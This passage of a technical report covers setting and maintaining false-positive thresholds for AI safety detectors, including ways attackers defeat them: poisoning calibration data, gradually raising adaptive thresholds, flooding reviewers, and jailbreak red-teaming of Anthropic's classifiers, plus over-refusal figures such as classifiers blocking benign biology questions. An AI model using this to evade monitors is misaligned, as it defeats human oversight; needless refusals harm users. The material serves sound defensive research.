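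Repairing the ranking did not reliably repair the FPR. Shire and Kim tested two versions of Duan's realignment, and both kept AUROC high. With a flexible linear map, the FPR was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests (the original 18 plus nine on their own fine-tuned models). With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, the FPR was off by that much in 13 tests. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to check its threshold on benign prompts.

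## Can the threshold be updated as traffic and models change?

Yes, but the operator needs recent items known to be benign, and live traffic is unlabeled. Methods that avoid labels either control the flag rate instead of the false-positive rate (FPR) or depend on an assumption about how traffic has changed. Updating is harder when the FPR limit is low, because setting a threshold for a 0.1% limit takes thousands of benign items, and traffic may change again before the operator has collected them.

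### Recalibrating at each release

The simplest update is to repeat the calibration on fresh benign items whenever the detector or the monitored model changes. If only the monitored model has changed, the operator can run the stored benign prompts through the new version and rescore them, which requires no new labels. This would correct the kind of drift that Shire and Kim measured, but not drift caused by new users.

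Cisco, which sells AI security products, wants its customers' thresholds to keep giving about the same FPR when it retrains its detectors. If a customer blocks about one request in 1,000, a new version shouldn't raise that to one in 200. In 2026 the company released Berlin's calibration method as open-source software for this purpose. For each new version, the developer estimates the FPR at every score from benign items, then converts the raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 corresponds to an FPR of 1%, 0.5 to 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. Customers keep the same threshold on that scale while the raw score behind it changes. The FPR of a policy that combines detectors still has to be measured separately. If a product blocks when either of two detectors passes 0.5, its FPR could be anywhere from 0.1% to 0.2%.

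Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, using 59,706 benign transactions for calibration and 139,315 others for testing. The table's last column gives the standard deviation of the error that sampling noise in the two sets would produce.

| Target FPR | Measured FPR | Error relative to target | Typical error from sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 1.023% | 2.3% | 5% |
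| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7% | 49% |

The errors at the two lowest targets are much smaller than one should expect, so another random split would probably give larger errors. At 0.01%, only 13 test transactions reached the threshold, and the 95% interval for the FPR runs from 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin also mentions that 24 benign calibration items share the highest score. If so, the lowest FPR above zero on the calibration set would be 0.04%, which is hard to reconcile with the last row.

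The test also provides little evidence about releases of an AI safety detector. It used one version of one fraud detector, and a random split made the calibration and test transactions alike. Berlin acknowledges that drift in benign traffic would shift the FPR at every threshold.

The method extrapolates below the lowest FPR that the sample supports by drawing a straight line through the two highest distinct points. With 1,000 calibration items, this affects every FPR budget below about 0.07%. A customer who sets a threshold of 0.7 can't see that it is based on two scores. Berlin recommends collecting more benign data instead of relying on the extrapolation.

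### Rolling quantiles and the label problem

A rolling quantile is the score that a fraction f of the most recent items exceed. The operator recomputes it continually from live traffic, without labels, so it fixes the flag rate at about f. If a share π of the traffic is harmful, the FPR is

FPR = (f − π × TPR) / (1 − π).

Suppose f is 0.1% and the detector catches 90% of attacks. If attacks make up 0.01% of traffic, the FPR is 0.091%, close to f. If attacks make up 0.1%, the FPR falls to 0.01%. If they make up 1%, the detector can still flag only one item in 1,000, so the threshold has to rise until at least nine in ten attacks get through. The rule protects benign users but can miss most attacks during a wave of them. An attacker could also deliberately send enough attacks to raise the threshold.

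Leaving flagged items out of the window causes the opposite problem, a threshold that gradually falls, because each new threshold is set at the top 0.1% of the scores that the last one let through. Even with no attacks and no drift, the FPR grows by about 0.1 percentage points with every full window and reaches 1% by the tenth.

A better solution is to review only the alarms, since an item that doesn't raise an alarm can't be a false alarm. When attacks are rare, the FPR is very nearly the number of confirmed false alarms divided by all traffic. At a 0.1% FPR, estimating the rate to within a quarter of its value then means reviewing perhaps a hundred alarms instead of labelling 64,000 items. To find out whether a lower threshold would be acceptable, the operator can log the items that would exceed it and review those too. This assumes that reviewers can tell a false alarm from a real one.

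A longer window keeps the flag rate closer to its target but takes longer to fill. For a target of 0.1%, a window of 64,000 items keeps the actual rate within about 25% of the target. A service with a million requests a day fills that window in an hour and a half, but one with 1,000 a day takes two months.

### Reweighting old benign data

If the operator knows how the mix of benign traffic has changed, old calibration data can stand in for new. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration item x a weight w(x), which is how much more common such items are in the new traffic than in the old. For a new item x, the threshold is the lowest calibration score t for which

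[w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration items that score above t] / [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over all calibration items] ≤ alpha.

If no calibration score meets this condition, the threshold is infinite. Equal weights give the ordinary conformal threshold. If the weights are right and the detector still gives each item the same score, the average guarantee holds on the new traffic.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

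(sum of w)² / (sum of w²).

The table shows what happens to 10,000 calibration items when one language becomes more common among benign users while scores within each language stay the same. The last column is the smallest budget that gives a finite threshold for a request in that language.

| Language's share, old → new | Weight of its items | Effective sample size | Smallest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
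| No change | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 5% → 20% | 4 | 6,786 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% → 10% | 100 | 925 | 0.99% |

In the last row, ten old items have to represent a tenth of the new traffic. At a 0.1% budget, the detector would never fire on a request in that language, even a harmful one. If the calibration set has no items in the language, no weighting can correct for their absence.

High-probability guarantees can be even stricter. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, a 2026 paper, gives an example in which a rare group has a weight of about 21 and everything else has a weight of about 0.99. A bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller, although the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth. The paper develops sharper bounds for such cases.

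Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target error rate of 10%. When they artificially changed the mix of test items, the ordinary conformal rule's error rate rose to 17.8%, while the rule using the true weights had an error rate of 9.2%. The weighted results varied more between trials than results without the shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

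Nobody knows the true weights for real traffic, but the operator can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old items from new ones. If the classifier gives an item a probability p of being new, its weight is p / (1 − p). In the same experiment, weights from each of two such classifiers gave an error rate of 9.0%. That is encouraging, but the data had only five input variables and the shift was smooth.

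A safety detector has a further problem, because the new items include attacks. Suppose that attacks make up 0.1% of live traffic and nearly all of them score as high as the top 0.1% of benign items. That range would then contain about twice the share of live traffic as of old benign items, so a classifier comparing the two would roughly double the weights there. The attacks would therefore raise the threshold, just as they do with a rolling quantile.

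### Favouring recent data

An operator who doesn't know how traffic has changed can reasonably guess that recent benign items resemble the next one more than old items do. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) fixes the weights in advance, for example at ρ^k for an item k places back, where ρ is slightly below 1. The new item gets a weight of 1, and the threshold formula is otherwise the same. If the data are exchangeable, the ordinary average guarantee still holds.

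When scores aren't exchangeable, Barber and colleagues bound how far the false alarm rate can exceed alpha. Suppose each calibration score's weight shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 with each newer item. If items are independent and their distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most ε per item, the excess is at most 2ε / (1 − ρ). If the distribution instead changed once, abruptly, k items ago, the excess is at most ρ^k.

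These bounds are of little use for small budgets. With a long history, the weights add up to about 1 / (1 − ρ), so the threshold is finite only if 1 − ρ is at most alpha. A 0.1% budget therefore requires ρ of at least 0.999. At that value, keeping the excess below another 0.1% requires ε of at most one in two million. After an abrupt change, the bound takes about 6,900 benign items to fall to 0.1%. Barber and colleagues point out that an additive bound can mean a large increase in errors when the target is very low.

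The method did well at a looser target of 10%. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, the unweighted rule had an error rate of 14.8% and the weighted rule 11.0%. After a random shuffle removed the drift, the rates were 10.1% and 9.2%, respectively. But this experiment used ρ = 0.99, which gives an infinite threshold for any budget below 1%.

The effective sample size is about 2 / (1 − ρ), or 2,000 items at ρ = 0.999, so only about two fall above a 0.1% threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that the variance of a weighted method can become very large when the effective sample size is small. The operator also has to know which recent items are benign. Otherwise, recency weighting only produces a rolling quantile in which older items gradually lose weight.

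### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the threshold by feedback, with no assumption about how the data change. The operator keeps a working budget, αₜ, and sets the threshold at the score that a fraction αₜ of the calibration items exceed. After each benign item, the operator updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η × (α − errₜ).

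Here errₜ is 1 if the item raised a false alarm and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. A false alarm lowers the working budget, which raises the threshold. Each benign item that passes without an alarm lowers the threshold slightly.

Adding up the updates over T benign items gives

average of errₜ − α = (α₁ − α at step T + 1) / (ηT).

The working budget can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so there are no false alarms and the budget rises again. Above 1, every item raises an alarm and it falls. The realised FPR is therefore within

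(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (ηT)

of the target, whatever the data look like.

Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005. With a 0.1% budget, the bound is about 201/T, so in the worst case it takes about two million labelled benign items to bring the false alarm rate within 0.01 percentage points of the target. If αₜ ends within 0.01 of where it started, 20,000 items are enough. The operator can get most of the labels with little effort by reviewing only the alarms and treating everything else as benign. When attacks are rare, this shortcut makes little difference to the result.

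More seriously, a step size of 0.005 is five times the budget, so one false alarm takes the working budget from 0.1% to about −0.4%. The detector then can't fire until about 800 more benign items have passed. In stable traffic with a large calibration set, it would be unable to fire about 45% of the time and would miss every attack in those periods. A step size of 0.0001 would avoid this, but the worst-case bound would then need 100 million items.

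A long-run average also permits bursts of false alarms. Suppose an automated client sends 100,000 benign requests that all score below the median of the calibration set. The working budget rises by 0.5, and the threshold falls to about the median. When ordinary traffic returns, the detector raises about 100 false alarms in the next 1,000 benign items, although the budget allows one. Over the whole period, the FPR is still almost exactly 0.1%.

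Gibbs and Candès's tests avoided these difficulties. They predicted stock volatility with a 10% target error rate, which is 20 times the step size, and they learned each day's true value soon afterwards. Over two-year windows, the adaptive method's error rate varied around 10% by about as much as chance alone would produce, while a fixed level's error rate strayed far from 10% in the four stocks they plotted. They chose those four from 12 because the fixed level had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method worked on all 12.

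Later versions address some of the weaknesses. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods, but this gives a bound on the FPR only if the FPR changes smoothly with αₜ. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the long-run guarantee still holds for bounded scores, and the threshold settles at the right quantile when the data are stable. But smaller steps make the threshold respond more slowly to the next change.

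*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past scores to adapt faster. The long-run guarantee still holds because it depends only on the update rule for αₜ, not on how the operator computes the scores, so a detector with random scores would also meet it.

### Following drift with extreme value theory

DSPOT, by Siffer and colleagues, subtracts a moving average before applying SPOT, and it needs no labels. It works when the whole distribution moves up or down slowly, but it doesn't help much if the tail itself changes, because the tail's parameters can't vary over time (*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series*, 2021).

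In one test, Siffer and colleagues ran DSPOT on satellite measurements of a magnetic field. Upward peaks became rarer after about 8,000 minutes, but the upper threshold stayed high because DSPOT keeps every earlier peak. The researchers suggest keeping only the most recent ones. The threshold can also stay too low after a sudden jump. Like SPOT, DSPOT leaves flagged scores out of its updates, so if all benign scores jump above the threshold, every item raises an alarm and the threshold never moves.

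Refitting the tail on a short window solves the memory problem but leaves too little data. In *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection*, Gibert, Patel and Chellappa (2015) wanted a 0.1% false-alarm rate for a camera system that detects broken rail fasteners. Its false alarms came in clusters because lighting and clutter affected neighbouring images alike. They found that fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 5% of a 100-image window, which is only five scores, gave worse results than a fixed threshold, while a long window didn't adapt at all.

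They set the shape parameter to zero and estimated the scale mostly from the training data, which count as 400 observations. The whole image sequence counts as 100 and the local window as about five, so nearly all the local adaptation comes from moving the cutoff rather than refitting the tail. At a 0.1% FPR, defect detection rose from 95.40% to 99.26% over 85 miles of track. A live detector couldn't copy this exactly, because each window is centred on the current image and so includes later ones.

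Smoothing the threshold reduces noise but delays the response. Alcarria and colleagues smooth their thresholds for spacecraft telemetry monthly and cap each change at 5%. After a lasting change in the data, a threshold updated this way takes at least 14 months to move halfway to its new level.

### Detecting drift and responding to it

An operator can keep the threshold fixed until a test finds that traffic has changed, instead of updating it continually. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal test martingales for this. The test computes a conformal p-value for each new item by comparing it with all the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test starts with a capital of 1 and bets against that pattern, multiplying the capital by 1 + b × (p − 0.5) after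 each item, where b is −1, 0 or 1. The capital is an e-process, so if the test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

They tried this on a stream that switched from white wines to red. At an alarm level of 100, the median delay ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on which score they monitored. The quickest score measured how far a wine's chemistry was from the training data, regardless of whether predictions had become worse. For a detector threshold, it makes more sense to monitor the suspicion score, since only changes in that score can affect the FPR.

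The capital shrinks while nothing changes, so a late change takes a long time to detect. In simulations of a million stable observations, the median capital fell to 10^(−1720). The CUSUM version avoids this by comparing the capital with its lowest earlier value. With this version, an alarm level of 400,000 keeps the chance of a false alarm below 1% over a million observations.

These bets are poor at detecting changes in the tail. Suppose 0.9% of benign items move to the very top of the score range, which raises the FPR from 0.1% to about 1%. A bet on small p-values increases the capital by about 50% on each of those items, but the capital still shrinks by about 4% per item overall, so the test would probably miss a tenfold increase in false alarms. A better bet multiplies the capital by 10 when p is at most 0.001 and by 0.991 otherwise. This bet is just as valid, and after the same change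 the capital would grow from 1 to 100 in roughly 330 items.

On unlabelled traffic, either test can also fire because attacks have increased. Daily cycles can set it off too, and Vovk and colleagues suggest feeding in items in shuffled batches to prevent this. An alarm from the test is therefore a reason to investigate, not to change the threshold automatically. A sensible response has four steps:

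1. Review recent detector alarms. If most are real attacks, leave the threshold alone.
2. If the monitored model has changed, rescore the stored benign prompts and recalibrate on them.
3. If benign traffic has changed, recalibrate on benign items from after the change.
4. Check the detection rate at the new threshold.

Vovk and colleagues suggest deciding how much old data is still usable by running the test backwards from the most recent items until it detects a change. While new data come in, the operator can either raise the threshold and miss more attacks, or keep it and send flagged items to human review instead of blocking them.

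## Do false-positive guarantees survive an adversary?

Whether a false-positive guarantee survives depends on what the adversary can change. An attacker who only disguises harmful items can't raise the false-positive rate (FPR), so the guarantee survives, although the detector may catch almost nothing. An attacker who gets items into the calibration data can invalidate the guarantee, and usually makes the threshold too high. An attacker can also leave the threshold alone and send so many suspicious-looking harmless items that nobody has time to review the real alarms.

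### Disguised attacks

A disguised attack, like any new kind of attack, can lower the detection rate, but it doesn't change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. Bista and colleagues contrast this with poisoning calibration data and manipulating legitimate traffic, which threaten exchangeability.

A detector might catch 90% of attacks in testing but almost none from someone who has learned to evade it. Many published detection rates, including those of Tehabsim and colleagues, were measured without such attackers. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. *Confidently Wrong* used a paraphraser with no access to the detectors' internals to show that even a weak adversary can exploit their reliance on particular content.

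### Contaminated calibration data

Suppose an operator has 10,000 calibration items and a 0.1% budget, so the conformal threshold is the tenth largest score. A few calibration items are attacks mislabelled as benign. Benign and attack scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, but benign scores have mean 0 and attack scores have mean 8. The table gives typical thresholds under three rules. The rule in the last column uses L-moments to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the top 200 scores.

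| Mislabelled attacks | Tenth largest score | Sigma rule, k = 3.09 | Generalized Pareto fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

With five mislabelled attacks, the tenth largest score is the fifth largest benign score, and the average FPR falls to 0.05%. With ten, the threshold is the lowest of the mislabelled scores, and the detector catches about 10 in 11 similar attacks. With twenty, it catches about 10 in 21. If an attacker chose the items and gave them higher scores than any real attack, ten would be enough to stop the detector from catching any real attacks.

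Twenty items are only 0.2% of the calibration set, but that is twice the false-positive budget. An attacker needs about alpha × n high-scoring items to control the threshold, so a 5% budget would require 500.

The sigma rule's threshold barely moves here because twenty items have little effect on the mean and standard deviation of 10,000. A single huge score can still inflate that threshold, as in the earlier example, but it would move the order statistic by only one rank. The generalized Pareto fit is fairly robust at a 0.1% budget, but extrapolating to smaller budgets magnifies the error. At 0.001%, ten mislabelled attacks raise its threshold from about 4.1 to 28, far above any attack.

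Contamination can also raise the FPR, but this takes many more items. If an attacker added 10,000 very low scores, the threshold would become the 20th largest of 20,000, and the average FPR would double to 0.2%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove a bound that covers both directions. If the calibration set has n₀ benign and n₁ harmful items, and F is the average share of the harmful ones that score at or below the threshold, then

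average FPR ≤ alpha − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] × (1 − alpha − F).

The FPR therefore stays within budget as long as F is at most 1 − alpha. Accidental contamination normally meets this condition, because a reasonable detector gives harmful items higher scores. An attacker can violate it by planting low-scoring items.

The experiments compared two repairs for image detectors on six data sets with a 1% budget. Blind trimming removes as many of the highest scores as there are harmful items, without checking whether those scores belong to harmful items. The other repair has a person label the 50 highest-scoring items and removes only the harmful ones. Detection is measured relative to calibration on a clean set.

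| Harmful share of calibration set | No repair: FPR, relative detection | Blind trimming: FPR | Labelling the top 50: FPR, relative detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8%, 86% | 1.7% | 1.0%, 100% |
| 3% | 0.5%, 65% | 2.7% | 1.0%, 98% |
| 5% | 0.4%, 51% | 3.6% | 0.8%, 91% |

Blind trimming fails because it also removes the high-scoring benign items that should set the threshold. Labelling 50 random items and calibrating on the benign ones fails too, since a 1% false-positive limit needs at least 99 benign items. Labelling items from the highest score down works well because only the highest scores affect the threshold. In the earlier example with twenty mislabelled attacks, the operator could stop after finding about ten benign items. That would take around 30 checks and give practically the same threshold as a clean set, provided the reviewers can recognise attacks.

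Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, split the calibration data into separate parts, calibrate on each, and let the parts vote. This lets them prove that a limited number of planted or altered items won't change a given decision. The method is less useful when the allowed false-positive rate is low. With 10,000 items in ten parts and a rate of 0.1%, each part's threshold is its highest score, so one planted item can disable it. Ten planted items could disable all the parts, and ten are also enough to control a single threshold set on the pooled data.

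### Thresholds that learn from live traffic

If the threshold adapts to live traffic, anyone who can send traffic can influence it. An attacker can raise it gradually, without any single step looking unusual, because each update counts recent scores as normal and so makes slightly higher scores acceptable next time.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how quickly an attacker can shift a detector that learns from the items it accepts. Their detector keeps an average of past accepted items and accepts new ones within a fixed radius of it. If the average covers a fixed window of n items, an attacker who controls all the traffic can move it by three radii with 3n items. If the detector keeps all past data, the same movement takes at least 19n items, but the detector also adapts more slowly to changes in honest traffic. On real web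 traffic, attacks on a fixed-window version succeeded after replacing at most 35% of the original data.

An attacker who supplies only a share ν of the traffic can move the average much less. The expected movement never exceeds ν / (1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. For a 5% share, that is about 0.05 radii. This bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal items as the average moves. Kloft and Laskov therefore also consider a detector that stops updating and returns to a safe state if its FPR rises too far, whose limit is only slightly looser.

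A rolling quantile has no such protection. At a target flag rate of 0.1%, an attacker who supplies slightly more than 0.1% of traffic can raise the threshold to the maximum possible score, and operators won't be able to tell from the flag rate.

Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold after each reported error, is vulnerable to false reports. If reviewers clear real attacks as false alarms, the threshold rises until genuine false alarms and wrongly cleared attacks together match the budget. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) shows that the long-run guarantee can fail in this way. Its bound on the gap between the actual and target error rates includes a term for the difference between the numbers of wrong reports in the two directions, divided by the total number of items. This term does not shrink to zero if an attacker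 can keep causing reports that are wrong in the same direction at a steady rate.

Random mistakes in the reports also bias the threshold. Most items are not errors, so flipping reports at random creates more false reports of errors than it hides real ones. In an image test with a 10% target, this made the standard method more cautious as the flip rate rose. For a detector, that would mean a threshold that is too high.

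Wang and colleagues propose two defences. One ignores reports when the threshold is outside the possible range of scores, since the correct answer is then certain. The other sometimes moves the threshold to an extreme to measure how often reports are wrong. This is impractical for a safety detector, which would have to let everything through or flag everything. An operator could instead put items with known labels into the review queue and count the mistakes. The operator may also learn the truth about only some items. Yang, Kim and Park's *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) gives an adaptive method for one version of this problem, in which the adversary can also react to earlier decisions.

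The simplest defence is to keep unvetted live traffic out of calibration. The operator can instead use vetted benign items from trusted sources, but these have to resemble real traffic, and curated prompts often don't. Delaying updates by a few weeks also helps, since it gives investigators time to remove data from accounts that turn out to be abusive.

Limiting each change to the threshold slows an attacker but doesn't stop one. If the threshold can move 1% per day, it can double in 70 days, so the operator should also limit how far it can move in total from the last vetted value. A drift alarm may miss such a slow change. In simulated control tasks, *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that detection jumped from almost 0% to almost 100% as drift became stronger, and the drift strength at which this happened varied more than tenfold with the detector's settings.

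Trimmed estimates resist extreme values, but they also remove the data that determine a tail threshold. If an operator drops the top 20 of 10,000 clean scores as a precaution and then calibrates for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the actual rate is about 0.3%.

### Flooding the reviewers

Kloft and Laskov also mention attackers who send junk to cause so many false alarms that the operator turns the detector off. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this junk, because the attacker chose it for its high scores, so it isn't exchangeable with the calibration set. The detector could flag all of it and still have an FPR of 0.1% on ordinary benign traffic.

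An example from Bista and colleagues shows how little junk this would take. A security team receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing, and its detector has a 1% FPR and catches 90% of phishing. That produces about 500 false alarms and 450 true ones. Suppose the team has just enough staff to review all 950, and an attacker adds 1,000 harmless emails that all trigger the detector. If the team reviews alarms in random order, it reviews only about 220 of the 450 true ones. The share of phishing that the detector catches and someone reviews falls from 90% to 44%, although the threshold and the detector are unchanged.

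Recalibrating on the new traffic would raise the threshold and could let more attacks through, which may be what the attacker wants. A better response is to limit how much of the queue one sender can fill, for example by grouping near-identical items or counting alarms per account. If the 1,000 emails came from ten accounts, counting per account would give the team ten extra cases to review. This works less well if the attacker can easily create accounts.

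### Guarantees for small changes to an input

Adversarially robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to inputs that an attacker has changed by a limited amount. With a threshold set on benign data, the FPR stays within budget even if someone tampers with benign items in this way to set off alarms.

One approach bounds how much an adversary can raise the score. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that if no allowed change can raise the score by more than M, adding M to the threshold restores the guarantee. M is hard to find directly for a complex model, so randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting scores. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a suitable rescaling of the average, a change of size r raises the smoothed score by at most r/σ. The guarantee must also account for the error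 in estimating the average from a limited number of noisy copies. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this correction often makes the prediction sets trivial, which would mean a detector never fires.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy of each input. Suppose a benign item has a probability p of exceeding the threshold once the noise is added. Moving the item by a distance r moves the cloud of possible noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the probability can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). The operator therefore calibrates for the stricter budget

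alpha′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(alpha) − r/σ).

The table shows the tradeoff for a 0.1% budget. The last two columns give the thresholds when the noisy benign scores follow a standard normal distribution and the power law P(S > s) = s^(−2), respectively.

| r/σ | Stricter budget | Smallest calibration set | Threshold, normal scores | Threshold, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 999 | 3.1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.017% | about 6,000 | 3.6 | 78 |
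| 1 | 0.0022% | about 46,000 | 4.1 | 215 |

This protection makes the detector miss many more attacks when scores are heavy tailed, because the threshold has to rise much further. At r/σ = 1, it rises by about a third for normal scores but almost sevenfold for the power law. Adding more noise lowers r/σ, but it also makes harmful items harder to tell from benign ones. The noise has to be fresh for every request, because an attacker who knows it in advance can break the guarantee.

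The main gain from using one copy is speed. Zargarbashi and colleagues processed 5,000 images in under three minutes, while a comparable method with 128 copies per image needed almost six hours. However, in a test that marked the parts of street scenes that might contain cars or pedestrians, the marked area had to grow by about a third to keep the guarantee under small changes.

None of this helps against disguised attacks, and the higher threshold makes them easier. To protect the detection rate, the operator would have to calibrate on harmful examples and lower the threshold, which would cause more false alarms. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) takes this approach for AI agents that use tools. Its procedure starts with a limit on missed unsafe actions per step and subtracts the most that an adversary of a given strength could add. If the limit is 0.1% and the adversary could add 0.04 percentage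 points, the operator calibrates for 0.06%. If the adversary could add 0.1 points or more, no allowance for missed actions remains, so the procedure blocks every action.

Robust guarantees are hardest to apply to free text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) measures how often a news classifier's answer can be certified to stay the same after a few token edits. The full certificate takes about 2,000 runs of the model per input by default. The paper also offers a substitute that needs only one run, but it covers only insertions and allows up to 5% false approvals on average.

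| Tokens changed | Certified, full method | Certified, cheap substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

Five tokens are only a few words, and a paraphrase can change nearly every word in a request while keeping its meaning. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies language models against synonym substitution, a more natural kind of change, but its guarantee doesn't cover a rewritten sentence or a translation. An attacker can also write a request from scratch, in which case there is no original text to measure the change from.

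## What false-positive rates have deployed safety detectors shown?

Developers have mostly published flag rates, which put an upper bound on the false-positive rate (FPR) but don't measure it. Anthropic's classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged about 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, so their FPR was probably no higher than that. The much broader classifiers on Claude Fable 5 triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch in June 2026. In a small outside test, these classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions.

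### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes three versions of Anthropic's first system. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version had a reported false-positive rate of about 1.74% on the same service. A third version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

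That last figure is the increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers, although later work often quotes it as the total refusal rate. Anthropic measured it on 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. If the classifiers' refusals simply added to the model's own, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.23% to 0.59%. The increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on traffic overall.

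The best-known evidence of robustness comes from the prototype, which refused 44% of traffic. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for getting past it, and participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic tested the chemical-weapons version with automated attacks instead. That version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held back from training, while the model without classifiers refused 14%. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

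The chemical-weapons version had one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points in refusals of multi-turn queries from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations
- refusal of at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries
- an increase of at most 5 points in refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

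This method is essentially an empirical quantile extended to two thresholds. It uses the attack data only to choose among the acceptable pairs. It leaves no margin for sampling error, and choosing the best of many pairs makes the true rates somewhat more likely to exceed the limits.

### The successor system

For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. This is a flag rate rather than a false-positive rate, because nobody had labelled the conversations as benign, but requests for help with weapons are presumably rare enough that the two rates are close. The main text doesn't give a sample size, so readers can't tell how precisely the thresholds achieve the 0.1% rate.

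One study compared four systems on production traffic. An exchange classifier reads the model's reply together with the user's request. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Production refusal rate | Relative compute cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries |
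|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The last row is the production system. Its 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment that ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in which the detector scored live traffic without acting on it.

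Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the earlier 0.38%, but the first row is a fairer comparison. With thresholds set at 0.1% on WildChat, the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic. The 0.38% is less comparable because it covered a different set of weapons, counted conversations instead of queries, and measured an increase in refusals. The new design probably accounts for only a small part of the apparent improvement in refusals. Its main benefits are lower compute use and, probably, better robustness.

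The first three systems had a stated target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, and their rates in production were between 36% and 73% of that target. Tehabsim and colleagues found the opposite when they moved thresholds from curated prompts to real conversations. WildChat may contain more requests that look like misuse than Claude's traffic does, which would explain the lower rates in production. For the system with two exchange classifiers, part of the drop comes from the design, because the 0.1% target applied to the second classifier alone and the first can only remove refusals.

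Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which gives the system the lowest discovery rate in the table, but the count is too small for a firm ranking. At the rate in the first row, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

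The saving in compute is much clearer. If the older design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the production system would add less than 1%.

### Why two stages allow a looser first threshold

The smaller of the two exchange classifiers passed about 10% of traffic to the larger one, and the probe in the production system passed about 5.5%. False alarms at this stage only use extra compute, so Cunningham and colleagues could set the first threshold in the version with two exchange classifiers low enough to flag the vast majority of their red-team examples.

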